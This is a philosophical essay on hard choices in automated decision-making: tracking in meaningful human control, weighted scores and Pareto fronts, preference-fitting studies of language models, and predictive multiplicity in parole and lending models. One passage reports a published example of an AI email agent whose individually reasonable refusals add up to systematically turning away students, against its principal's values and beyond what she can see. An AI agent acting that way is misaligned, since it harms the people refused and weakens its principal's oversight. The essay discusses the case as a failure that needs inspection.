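Kozlovski's best example against numerical weights is a mutiny. Soldiers have rebelled over unpaid wages, poor conditions or extended service, and commanders' responses have ranged from negotiation to executions. The officer in charge has to consider what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing, and to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be obviously absurd to have a decision support system, software that recommends a decision which a person then takes, give every factor a precise weight and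 calculate the ideal response. He thinks several responses are valid, and that no amount of information or computing power would reveal a best one.

The example makes precise weights look silly, but it doesn't show that the reasons leave the choice open. A real officer doesn't know whether leniency will calm the unit or encourage the next mutiny, and that ignorance could explain much of his difficulty. To rule out that explanation, we have to imagine that he knows how each response would turn out and still can't rank them. I find that believable when one response would be more just and another would restore order sooner, but it rests on the same kind of judgement as the comparison between pie and sorbet.

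More modestly, the software could use a range of reasonable weights for each factor and discard a response only if some alternative beats it on every weighting in the range. This would presumably rule out executing the whole unit over a complaint about wages. The officer would then get a shortlist and be told that the software can't rank the options on it. This is close to Broome's idea of comparing options on every legitimate sharpening of a vague standard, and it doesn't require anyone to believe in an exact unit of justice.

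In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) argues that vehicles can't respond to human reasons unless they can identify the relevant people and quantify the reasons behind those people's actions. But Suryana's interviews with experts on automated vehicles suggest that reasons depend heavily on context, and that several often apply at once, from general norms to the details of operating the vehicle. Suryana concludes that reasons don't function as fixed values or as isolated cost terms, the separate penalties that planning software adds up when it compares possible paths.

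These claims are compatible, because the number assigned to a reason can change with the situation. For instance, a cyclist's need for space might count for more on a wet road. Suryana's method evaluates a vehicle's possible trajectories against the reasons of the people involved, combines the results across reasons and people, and uses a final score to select a trajectory.

A single final score ranks any two trajectories as better, worse or equal, however sensitive the numbers are to context, so it can't represent that the reasons leave the choice open. This may be acceptable for a car overtaking a cyclist, since the car has to act quickly and trajectories with nearly the same score may well be similar. It is harder to accept for transplants, where two patients with nearly the same score can have very different claims and one of them will not get the organ.

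### How much responsiveness tracking requires

None of these proposals determines which patient to choose, but this counts against tracking only if tracking requires the reasons to determine that choice. On a strong reading, the relevant reasons must fix a single output, and the system must give it. On a weak reading, the output only has to be one of the eligible options, and the system must change it if it stops being eligible. Kozlovski doesn't distinguish these readings, and his argument needs something close to the strong one.

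To state the difference more exactly, let R be the relevant reasons in a situation, E(R) the set of options eligible given those reasons, and f(R) the system's output. Both readings apply to the actual situation and to a broad range of other possible ones.

- **Strong reading:** for every R in the range, E(R) contains exactly one option, and f(R) is that option.
- **Weak reading:** for every R in the range, f(R) belongs to E(R).

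Suppose the software recommends B for the organ. If a new test shows that B's body would reject it, the software must change its recommendation under both readings. If the test shows only that A is slightly healthier than the file said, B may still be eligible, and in that case the weak reading allows the software to keep recommending B.

The strong reading, as stated, fails even when two options are exactly tied. Kozlovski accepts that a random choice is rational in that case, so he would have to make an exception for ties. He could justify the exception by saying that in a tie the reasons at least establish that the options are equally good, which they don't do for A and B.

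The 2018 definition requires only that a system be "responsive" to the relevant moral reasons, which fits either reading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's explanation mostly supports the weak one. They want a system to change its behaviour when changes in the reasons "justify a change of plans", and many changes don't. The theory they adapt also requires only "moderate" responsiveness, which concerns strong reasons to act differently. Veluwenkamp summarises its requirement as recognising the relevant reasons in many circumstances and acting on some of them in some circumstances. A slight improvement in A's health is not a strong reason to abandon B, so software that sticks with B could easily be moderately responsive.

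There is some evidence for the strong reading too. Nozick's conditionals, from which the tracking condition takes its name, are about true and false beliefs, and there is only one correct answer to whether children are present at a target. The formula in Baum and colleagues, that a system tracks a reason if and only if a different reason would have led to different behaviour, also sounds strict, but we can't take it completely literally. If A has by far the better claim, making A a little healthier changes the reasons but should not change the recommendation. The formula is only plausible if it means that some large enough change in the reason would alter the output, which is compatible with the weak reading.

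I think the best argument for the weak reading is that the strong one excludes too many cases of control. If control required a person's reasons to fix her choice, nobody would control the hard choices in their own lives, whether or not a machine was involved. But a person who becomes a lawyer when she could just as reasonably have become a clarinettist is responsible for becoming a lawyer, and it would be very odd for a theory of ordinary responsibility to imply otherwise.

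But when her reasons run out, something of her own decides the matter, such as what she wants, in Raz's view, or what she commits herself to, in Chang's. In the software, the deciding factor could be the order in which the files arrived, which nobody may ever have thought about.

If you ask a taxi driver to take you to any hotel on the seafront, your reasons explain why you end up on the seafront, but not which hotel you end up at. On the weak reading, people's reasons control the allocation of organs in the same limited way. They ensure that the organ goes to someone with an eligible claim, but they don't determine whether it goes to A or B.

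People can at least check for this weaker kind of control. A hospital can test software against the weak reading by using cases in which some option is clearly ineligible and seeing whether the software ever recommends it. To test it against the strong reading, the hospital would need to know the one right patient in every case, and in a hard choice there isn't one. Suryana reports from driving simulator experiments that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events, but that we can't infer tracing from behaviour alone. Likewise, the hospital's test could show that the software stayed within the eligible options, but not who was responsible for how it chose among them.

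### Whose reasons they are

Some defenders of the framework want to use tracking to help identify who is responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that knowing whose reasons a system responds to lets us determine which people are, or could be, in control of it. Veluwenkamp argues that this is incompatible with a common view about moral reasons.

His argument uses a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If you have a reason to visit a woman because she is your mother, the reason is agent-relative, and a stranger doesn't share it. If the reason is only that the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, it is agent-neutral. It would then be just as good a reason to visit somebody else whom the visit would make equally happy. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

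1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. On the framework as its defenders present it, tracking plays an important role in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking can't play that role.
4. So the framework is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose utilitarianism is true and a self-driving car injures someone. Then every moral reason the operator had was also a reason for the designer. Even if we know the car tracked these reasons perfectly, we can't use that to single out either the operator or the designer.

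Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses for defenders of the framework. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would put them at odds with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but they would lose the support of the theory of responsibility that made tracking attractive. Or they could let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible, and require only that the system track the relevant normative reasons, whoever has them. He considers the third the most plausible.

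Another reply, from Baum and colleagues, appeals to people's roles. They accept that a norm of confidentiality might ultimately rest on reasons that everyone shares. But they argue that when the head of a research group instructs an AI system, the norm applies to her as a member of her institution, and the system tracks it as her reason. This seems reasonable, though it restricts the framework to cases where someone has a suitable role, as Baum and colleagues accept.

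A role can determine whose reasons count without settling the choice, since the doctor's role gives her reasons to care for both A and B. Veluwenkamp's preferred option fits better with the weak reading of tracking. If tracking doesn't have to identify the responsible person, it matters less that the reasons don't determine a single output, so long as we can trace how the system chooses among eligible options back to someone.

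### Choosing among the eligible options

Even so, checking outputs one at a time would miss some bad systems. Imagine software that identifies the eligible patients flawlessly and then recommends a man whenever one is eligible. Every recommendation is for an eligible patient, but the software discriminates against women. To exclude it, we have to apply the tracking condition to how the system selects as well as to what it selects. The framework allows this, because its idea of a system includes the hospital and its policies, and there are very strong moral reasons against a policy of favouring men.

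Baum and colleagues describe a similar failure in AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions with little human oversight. In their example, an agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as that the slot is taken or the topic is peripheral. But over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she couldn't discover it from any single refusal.

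Their remedy is a "normative agenda" that she writes in advance. It sets out the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, broader considerations for cases that the specific rules don't settle, and when the agent must hand a matter back to a person. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Her inspection could well catch the neglected students, and a similar inspection of a hospital's allocations could catch the preference for men.

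But the broader considerations can also fail to settle the matter. Baum and colleagues suggest treating reasons as partially ordered defaults that other considerations can defeat. A partial order can leave two considerations unranked, so it can represent a hard choice in a way a single score can't. But an agent that has to answer an email must still choose a reply, even when the considerations are unranked.

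The system might hand the decision back to a person, but the triggers Baum and colleagues list for this are things like uncertainty, novelty, high stakes and drift over time. An agent could be certain that the reasons permit either of two replies to a routine request, and then none of these triggers would apply. Designers could add a trigger for hard choices if the agent can recognise them.

Baum and colleagues also expect reasonable people in comparable positions to write different agendas, and the same goes for ways of choosing among eligible patients. A hospital could choose by waiting time, by the chance of surviving the first year, or by lot, and the reasons might permit any of these. Still, people can more easily take responsibility for a general procedure than for an unexplained preference for A, because they can discuss the procedure before they know whom it will favour. If nobody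 chooses a procedure, the software will still recommend a patient, using whatever procedure its design happens to contain.

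## How optimising systems produce an answer anyway

That procedure is very often a sum. The designers rate each option on every factor they want the system to consider, decide how much each rating counts, and program the system to select the option with the best total. Engineers call this scalarisation because it turns several objectives into one number. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that such a system can't recognise a hard choice, even though it readily produces an answer to one.

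### How a single score ranks everything

Suppose a system has n objectives. Let f₁(x) be how well option x does on the first objective, f₂(x) how well it does on the second, and so on. Let w₁ to wₙ be the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The score is then

S(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

and the system selects the option with the highest S.

Once every option has a score, each one counts as better than, worse than or exactly as good as every other. Decision theorists call this completeness and usually treat it as an axiom about rational preferences. Hard choices violate it. But a designer who writes a scoring formula doesn't have to argue for completeness or even think about it, because the scores are complete even if the values behind them aren't.

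One of Wang's two main cases is a self-driving car. At every time step, the planning software scores possible trajectories with a cost function, where a lower score is better. The function adds weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, keeping to the centre of the lane and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and much of the research is on finding ranges of weights that make a planner reliable in different driving conditions.

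According to Wang, nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. But the weights still affect how it is distributed. If a car gives cyclists slightly less room to save a few seconds, it does so every time it overtakes, because of the weights on safety and progress. An engineer who found those weights by testing can explain why the car drives reliably, but she would find it much harder to explain why saving the passenger a few seconds is worth that much risk to the cyclist. Probably nobody asked her to decide this.

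### Two applicants

A smaller example shows what happens to a hard choice inside such a formula. An employer uses software to rank two applicants on experience and teamwork. A scores 8 on experience and 4 on teamwork, and B scores 5 and 8. If w is the weight on experience, the weight on teamwork is 1 − w, and the totals are:

- A: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w
- B: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

At w = 0.6, A leads by 6.4 to 6.2. At w = 0.5, B leads by 6.5 to 6.0. They tie when 4 + 4w = 8 − 3w, which gives w = 4/7, or about 0.571.

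Suppose the employer has thought carefully about the job and can defend any weight from 0.5 to 0.6, but nothing more precise. Her reasons then don't settle whether to hire A or B. But the software needs a single value of w, and almost any value someone enters will produce a winner.

Setting w at exactly 4/7 doesn't represent her situation any better, because the software then reports a tie. To see how a tie differs from her situation, suppose, as in the small improvement argument, that B improves a little: a good reference raises B's teamwork score to 8.25.

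| Weight on experience | A | B | B after the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| 4/7 | 6.29 | 6.29 | 6.39 |
| 0.6 | 6.40 | 6.20 | 6.30 |

At w = 4/7, B now wins, as it should if the two had been equally good. But this does not settle the employer's choice, because A still leads at 0.6 and B at 0.5. B's teamwork score would have to rise above 8.5 before B led at every weight she can defend.

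She also can't tell from the totals whether a lead depends on the weights. Suppose an applicant C scores 7.8 on experience and 3.8 on teamwork. C scores lower than A on both, so C loses to A at every weight. At w = 0.6, C's total is 6.2, the same as B's original total. Someone who sees only these totals can't tell that a small change in w would put B ahead of A, while no change would put C ahead.

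A weighted sum can even make it impossible for an applicant to rank first. D scores 6 on both criteria, so her total is 6 at every weight. A beats her at any weight above 0.5, and B beats her at any weight below 2/3, so no value of w puts her first. An employer who wants somebody reasonably good at both might still sensibly prefer her.

### Pareto optimisation

Another method, Pareto optimisation, uses no weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The algorithm discards every dominated option and returns the rest, called the Pareto front. Here it would discard C and return A, B and D.

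Wang's other main case is a study of liver transplants that uses this method. When a deceased donor's liver becomes available, somebody has to decide how far it may travel. Sharing livers nationwide gives the sickest patients access to them wherever they live. But longer journeys cost more and keep the organ in cold storage without a blood supply for longer, which is risky.

In 2020, Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used historical US records to simulate hundreds of organ allocation policies from seven general schemes. One policy, for example, ranked every candidate in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, how much access varied between regions, how far the organs travelled and how sick the recipients were. They then plotted the policies on the Pareto front, where any gain on one measure means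 a loss on another, and left policymakers to choose among them.

Each policy produces a single ranking of patients, so once the authorities adopt a policy, the computer has no hard choices between patients to make. The authorities make the hard choice instead, when they decide how many extra deaths are acceptable in return for more equal access between regions. People can see this choice and argue about it, which they can't easily do with a weight inside a car's planner.

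However, a Pareto front can include options that don't present a hard choice. Applicant E scores 1 on experience and 8.1 on teamwork. Nobody else scores above 8 on teamwork, so nobody dominates E, and E is on the front. But E beats B only if experience gets a weight of less than about 0.024, which hardly any employer could defend. Wang gives a more extreme example, a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are on the front because each provides something the other doesn't.

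The front doesn't separate hard choices from ties either. If a shopper can have three apples and four oranges or one apple and seven oranges, neither bundle dominates the other, whether she is exactly indifferent between them or can't rank them.

### Goodman's argument from the utility model

Goodman had already argued that hard choices limit what AI can do. He starts from the "utility model" of rational choice, in which preferences are complete and transitive, so a function can assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The model lets us infer a lot from a few choices. If Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, and likes pie with cream better than plain pie, we can predict that she will pick pie with cream over sorbet. But if the pie and the sorbet are on a par, the prediction may be wrong, because her first choice didn't show that she considered the pie at least as good.

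Goodman thinks that machine learning depends on the same model. We can put his argument like this:

1. Machine learning requires an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number.
2. Any two numbers are either equal or one is greater.
3. Options on a par are not equal, and neither is better.
4. So no objective function can represent options on a par.
5. So machine learning can't resolve a choice between them.

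The assumption is explicit in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of one reward signal. Goodman concludes that we should reject the hypothesis for hard choices.

Goodman makes a similar objection to inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about human values and learn them by observing what people choose. Goodman replies that someone facing a hard choice has no reward function for the machine to find. On Chang's theory, she may create some of her reasons by committing herself, and an observer can't infer these from her behaviour. Goodman also cites psychologists who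 find that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. For instance, asking people to choose between two things can give systematically different results from asking them to put a price on each.

The step from 4 to 5 is too quick, because an objective function measures how well a system performs and need not rank the options the system is considering. For example, researchers could take pairs of patients that experts had labelled "A is better", "B is better", "equal" or "hard choice", and train a classifier to predict the labels. They would measure its accuracy with a single number, but it could still output "hard choice". Goodman's argument works better against software whose objective function is supposed to be a person's utility, such as a program that recommends the best option for that person.

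### The Identification Problem

Wang agrees that current AI can't deal with hard choices but criticises how Goodman and Chang argue for this. Chang doesn't say what sort of AI she means, and Goodman covers only reinforcement learning and supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers). Neither discusses advanced language models, although Goodman wrote before ChatGPT existed. Wang also complains that they don't clearly explain why a machine must recognise hard choices to choose for us, and that they propose nothing constructive. The last complaint is a little unfair, since Wang also reports Chang's proposal that a machine should stop at a hard choice and wait for a person.

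A well-designed self-driving car will never accept a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian to arrive slightly earlier, and small changes to either option won't alter this. Wang nevertheless denies that the car responds to a reason, because that would require intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about something, which no known AI has. Chang defines a hard choice in terms of a person's reasons, so Wang thinks it unhelpful to apply the definition to machines. The tracking condition can withstand this objection because it applies to people and machines together, and the people have intentionality.

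Wang diagnoses an "Identification Problem", in which AI agents that work by optimising can't tell a hard choice from a tie or a clear preference. A single score turns every hard choice into one of the other two, and a Pareto front mixes all three together. An engineer couldn't identify hard choices just by measuring how undecided a system is, either. A system that assigns a probability of 50% to each of two actions has high "policy entropy", but this can also happen because the options are equal or because the system lacks information.

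This seems right about the standard methods, but computers aren't limited to those methods. Like the officer's software in the mutiny case, a program could try every weight from 0.5 to 0.6 and find that A wins at some and B at others. Wang sketches a more general version of this idea, but somebody would still have to specify which weights are defensible.

Wang describes three ways in which the Identification Problem can cause trouble. The "blockage problem" arises when a system has to balance several human values, such as efficiency and fairness, and no precise set of weights is the correct one. Even if all experts in ethics agreed about the values and had no doubts, they could still agree that several formulas for combining the values are permissible, and that this makes some choices hard. A system with one formula can't represent that judgement. Pure utilitarianism and theories that put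 principles in a strict order of priority avoid the problem, but Wang notes that these are not popular in work on AI alignment.

It is less clear what this rules out. If the system uses one of the permissible formulas, it will choose an option that the experts also consider permissible, which is enough for the weak reading of tracking. But it misrepresents the kind of choice involved. That matters to the doctor, who has to decide how closely to examine a recommendation and would want to know that the software could as easily have recommended B.

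The "untrustworthiness problem" is about how people regard such a system. If Sartre's student had found it easy to choose between his mother and the Free French, we would think something was wrong with him. Wang suggests that we might likewise hesitate to trust a machine that never finds any choice hard. But the student's ease would worry us because it would suggest that he didn't care much about his mother or the war, and we don't expect a machine to care about either.

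The "unreliability problem" seems more serious. Developers often train systems on what people choose, assuming that choices reveal preferences. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have already preferred Lisbon, may have been unable to rank the two and just picked one, or may have deliberated until she came to prefer Lisbon. Her booking looks the same in all three cases. In the hiring example, if the employer picks A over B for no particular reason, software that treats this as a preference will wrongly infer that the employer gives experience a weight above 4/7. It may then apply that weight to everyone who applies later.

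Researchers could offer people a separate answer for options they can't rank. Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish being unable to rank options from being indifferent or unsure, and thinks relying on a small group of experts instead would be undemocratic.

### Whether an artificial tie-break does any harm

Someone could accept all of this and still reply that if reason permits either option and the system has to choose one, an arbitrary weight may be as good a way to decide as any. Wang concedes a lot to this reply. Picking arbitrarily seems entirely appropriate for a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, though not for one like the student's. People have long let ordinary software choose for them without expecting it to recognise hard choices. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its own purpose and could be dangerous. Wang adds that picking at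 random is fast, takes few resources and may be fairer.

This is convincing for a single choice where little is at stake, but less so for a system that makes the same kind of choice many times, because a fixed weight favours the same kind of option every time. Suppose 100 employers use the hiring software with w at 0.6, and each has one applicant like A and one like B. All 100 jobs go to people like A. With w at 0.5, all 100 go to people like B. If the employers tossed coins, each group would get about half. Each decision made by the software is defensible on its own, but people like B lose all 100 jobs only because someone set w to 0.6 instead of 0.5.

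Everyone can also see that a coin toss is arbitrary, but a manager who sees scores of 6.4 for A and 6.2 for B may well believe that A is the better applicant, and may tell B so.

### Language models

A language model doesn't fit this account neatly. When a doctor asks a chatbot about two patients, it produces text piece by piece rather than adding up weighted scores, and it may well write that the choice is hard and explain what favours each patient. Wang accepts this, but argues that the model is playing the part of someone who chooses. It has no objective of its own to enjoy the seafood in Lisbon. Developers do balance objectives such as accuracy and safety in training, but they use reward models that give single scores.

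A model that can describe a choice as hard may still not treat it as hard when it has to choose. Researchers have begun to measure whether models' choices form a complete and stable ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claimed that they increasingly do as models get larger. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The prompt told the model to respond only with "A" or "B". The researchers put the options in both orders and fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

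P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference between two utilities into a probability. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

This is decent evidence that the preferences are transitive, but not that they are complete, because the models could not answer that they preferred neither option. Mazeika and colleagues used the decisiveness and consistency of the answers as a proxy for completeness, but forcing a choice encourages both. Their formula also cannot represent hard choices. If μ(x) equals μ(y), the probability of preferring x is 0.5, and the slightest rise in μ(x) takes it above 0.5, just as the slightest improvement to B breaks the tie at w = 4/7.

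In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models the option of answering "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing a side. When the models compared values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%, depending on the model. The models also chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and the researchers compared the ranking of 16 values from these choices with the ranking from the abstract comparisons. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about the values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could be neutral in both, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because too few definite choices remained.

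So forced choices had produced many preferences that disappeared when the models could answer "depends". This doesn't show that the models recognised hard choices. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy varies with the situation, so "depends" is a sensible answer, and training may also make models prone to giving it.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to a small improvement test. They took 100 statements from *Utility Engineering* and used a language model to write seven versions of each, from worst to best. They then paired every version with 30 other statements and ran each comparison 20 times. A model that prefers a statement to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of it, so it should never choose the statement less often as the versions get better. This held in 59.5% of cases on average across 16 model configurations, and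 in 80.1% for the best configuration. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

Larger models weren't clearly more consistent. Reasoning before answering made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more consistent, raising the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure.

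Ajayi and colleagues interpret the reversals as incoherence, but incomplete preferences could produce them too. Someone who can't rank A and B but has to choose might pick A over B today and B over a slightly better A tomorrow, and neither pick would be irrational. They point out that the models usually chose decisively, with rates near 0 or 1, which doesn't look like arbitrary picking. However, they ran the models at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from the output, so even an arbitrary pick would tend to repeat unless it depended on the order of the options. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree a lot. Either explanation would fit that result, which is weak evidence anyway because the test had only one set of statements about religion and three about personal freedom.

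In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained such inconsistencies better than a single utility function. These models resemble the employer who can defend several weights, except that she knows more than one ranking is defensible, whereas a model may just follow one ranking in one answer and a different one in the next.

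Wang argues that choices alone can't show whether a model treats two options as a hard choice, a tie or a matter of uncertainty. Researchers could learn more by combining the designs of Mahajan and Ajayi. They would let the model decline to rank two options, then improve one slightly and ask again. But a model that still declined might only be imitating what people write about such choices.

The fitted utilities may also have little effect on anything besides the answers to these questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. A panel of other language models judged the work without knowing the outcomes. Work for a highly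 ranked outcome beat work for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to make an effort, their work won 76.8% of the time.

Models also have trouble with other people's incomplete preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested them on matching and allocation problems, which are somewhat like deciding who gets an organ. The models often selected a solution with a different property from the one they had stated as their aim, and did so more when the preferences were incomplete or tied.

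Some developers use language models to supply the numbers for an optimiser. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes systems in which a model turns a person's description of what she wants into scores or comparisons, and a separate procedure uses these to rank the options. One consistency check compares the difference between a model's answers about two offers with the compensation it gives when asked about the same offers directly. The two should agree, but as the paper's title indicates, such judgements are not self-consistent. If a person told a system like this that she couldn't decide between two flats, it could still score each flat and recommend the one with the higher score.

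## When the data and the accuracy target allow several models

In the hiring example, the winner depended on the weight somebody gave to experience. Software for lending or parole usually learns its weights from past cases instead. Its designers decide what it should predict, which records to use and how accurate it must be, and they may have good reasons for each decision. But many models can meet these requirements and still disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and describe the task as "underspecified" because the requirements don't single out one model. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman had already described equally good models with conflicting accounts of the data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

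This is different from reasons underdetermination. When the reasons favour neither patient, the software makes no mistake by recommending either. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and that question may have a correct answer. If one model predicts that she will and another predicts that she won't, one of them is wrong. The designers' reasons still don't determine which model to use, even if there is a fact about whether she will repay.

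Whether a loan applicant will repay may have no correct answer yet if repayment depends partly on chance, such as whether she falls ill next year. Chance also affects the records that models learn from, since two past borrowers with the same prospects may have had different luck. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) measure how much a model's predictions could have changed if the outcomes in its training data had turned out differently. They find that the effect is often larger for certain groups of people.

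### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Suppose a lender tests two models, K and L, on the files of ten people who have already had loans.

| Applicant | What happened | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaid | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | Repaid | Approve | Approve |
| 3 | Repaid | Approve | Approve |
| 4 | Repaid | Approve | Reject |
| 5 | Repaid | Reject | Approve |
| 6 | Defaulted | Approve | Reject |
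| 7 | Defaulted | Reject | Approve |
| 8 | Defaulted | Reject | Reject |
| 9 | Defaulted | Reject | Reject |
| 10 | Defaulted | Reject | Reject |

Both models are right about eight people, so the lender can't choose between them on accuracy. Both also approve five people, but they give different results for applicants 4, 5, 6 and 7.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two measures of such disagreement. Both start from a baseline model h₀, normally the most accurate one, and the set S of competing models whose error rate is at most ε higher than the baseline's.

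- **Ambiguity** is the share of people for whom at least one competing model contradicts the baseline.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that could change if the designers replaced the baseline with one competing model.

For n people with files x₁ to xₙ, the formulas are

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

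where 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they don't. Ambiguity lets us pick a different competing model for each person, whereas discrepancy makes us pick one model for everybody.

With K as the baseline and L as its only competitor, both measures are 40%. Now add a model M that is wrong only about applicants 3 and 8. M's predictions differ from K's for four applicants (3, 5, 6 and 8), so discrepancy stays at 40%. Ambiguity rises to 60%, because only applicants 1, 2, 9 and 10 get the same prediction from all three models. Under the interpretation in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), ambiguity is the share of cases the lender would have to decide in some other way if it refused to rely on software for applicants who got conflicting predictions.

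Higher accuracy limits how much models can disagree. Two yes-or-no predictions can differ only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. K is wrong about 20% of people, so the maximum is 40%, which the example reaches. If K were wrong about only 5%, no equally accurate model could disagree with it about more than 10%. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of 1,500 medical models, likewise found less multiplicity when higher-capacity models were more accurate.

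### Predicting who will reoffend

Marx and colleagues applied their measures to eight American datasets, mostly about whether people were rearrested. One dataset came from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, and covered 5,380 people. The best linear model was wrong about roughly a third of them. Among models with at most one percentage point more error, one reversed 17% of the best model's predictions, and 44% of people received a different prediction from at least one of these models than from the best model. This second share, the ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. In the data on violent reoffending, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

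These figures describe the worst case, because for each person the researchers searched for the most accurate model that would reverse that person's prediction. When they instead compared 1,100 models from a standard statistics package, ambiguity on the COMPAS data was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. A developer who tries a few models could therefore conclude there is little multiplicity when a thorough search would find a lot.

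Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a case based on RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to classify prisoners as low, medium or high risk. Judges consider the resulting staff evaluations when they decide on parole. From records of 17,542 releases, the researchers built alternative models that add up whole-number points. They kept 78 that were within about one percentage point of the best and had similarly small differences in error rates between groups. They required that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score.

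Among the 1,881 people released in 2019, a random pair of these models gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and most of the differences were for people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo conclude that multiplicity was limited, and suggest that the extra requirements on fairness and rehabilitation may have helped reduce it by excluding models.

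But for roughly 30% of people, the prediction depended on the choice of model, a share well within the range that Marx and colleagues found. The true share could be higher, because the researchers didn't test whether an acceptable model outside their 78 would reverse the prediction for a given person.

### Language models as classifiers

Language models that sort people or documents into categories have the same problem. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate tested several in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026). In one task, a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from a text listing their age, job and similar details. In another, BERT, an early language model, predicted whether two sentences meant the same thing. For each task and type of model, the researchers trained many copies that differed only in their random seed,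 a number that determines settings such as the order of the training examples. They kept 100 copies with error rates within three percentage points of the best.

The researchers wanted to know which predictions a person should check. Their method flags a case if the average prediction is close to the threshold or if small changes to the input alter the models' predictions. They capped the share of cases sent to a person at 15 percentage points above the error rate. With a single copy of BERT on the sentence task, about 7% of all cases were wrong and not flagged. With all 100 copies, almost none were, and ten copies worked nearly as well. Banerjee and colleagues warn, however, that models can agree and all be wrong.

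A single model's confidence can't replace a comparison between models. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) found that language models trained on datasets such as German credit records could be confident in predictions that equally good models contradicted. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports ambiguity of up to about 50% among similarly accurate models that differ because of randomness in training. It also finds that a larger set of such models doesn't necessarily have higher ambiguity.

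There are figures for hiring too, but they don't isolate multiplicity. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgements on 39% of CVs, but the researchers had not matched the models for accuracy. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, changed how CVs presented the same qualifications. After these changes, the model best at identifying stronger candidates still reversed 29.6% of its choices between pairs. This is instability within one model rather than disagreement between models, although the distinction may not matter to a rejected applicant.

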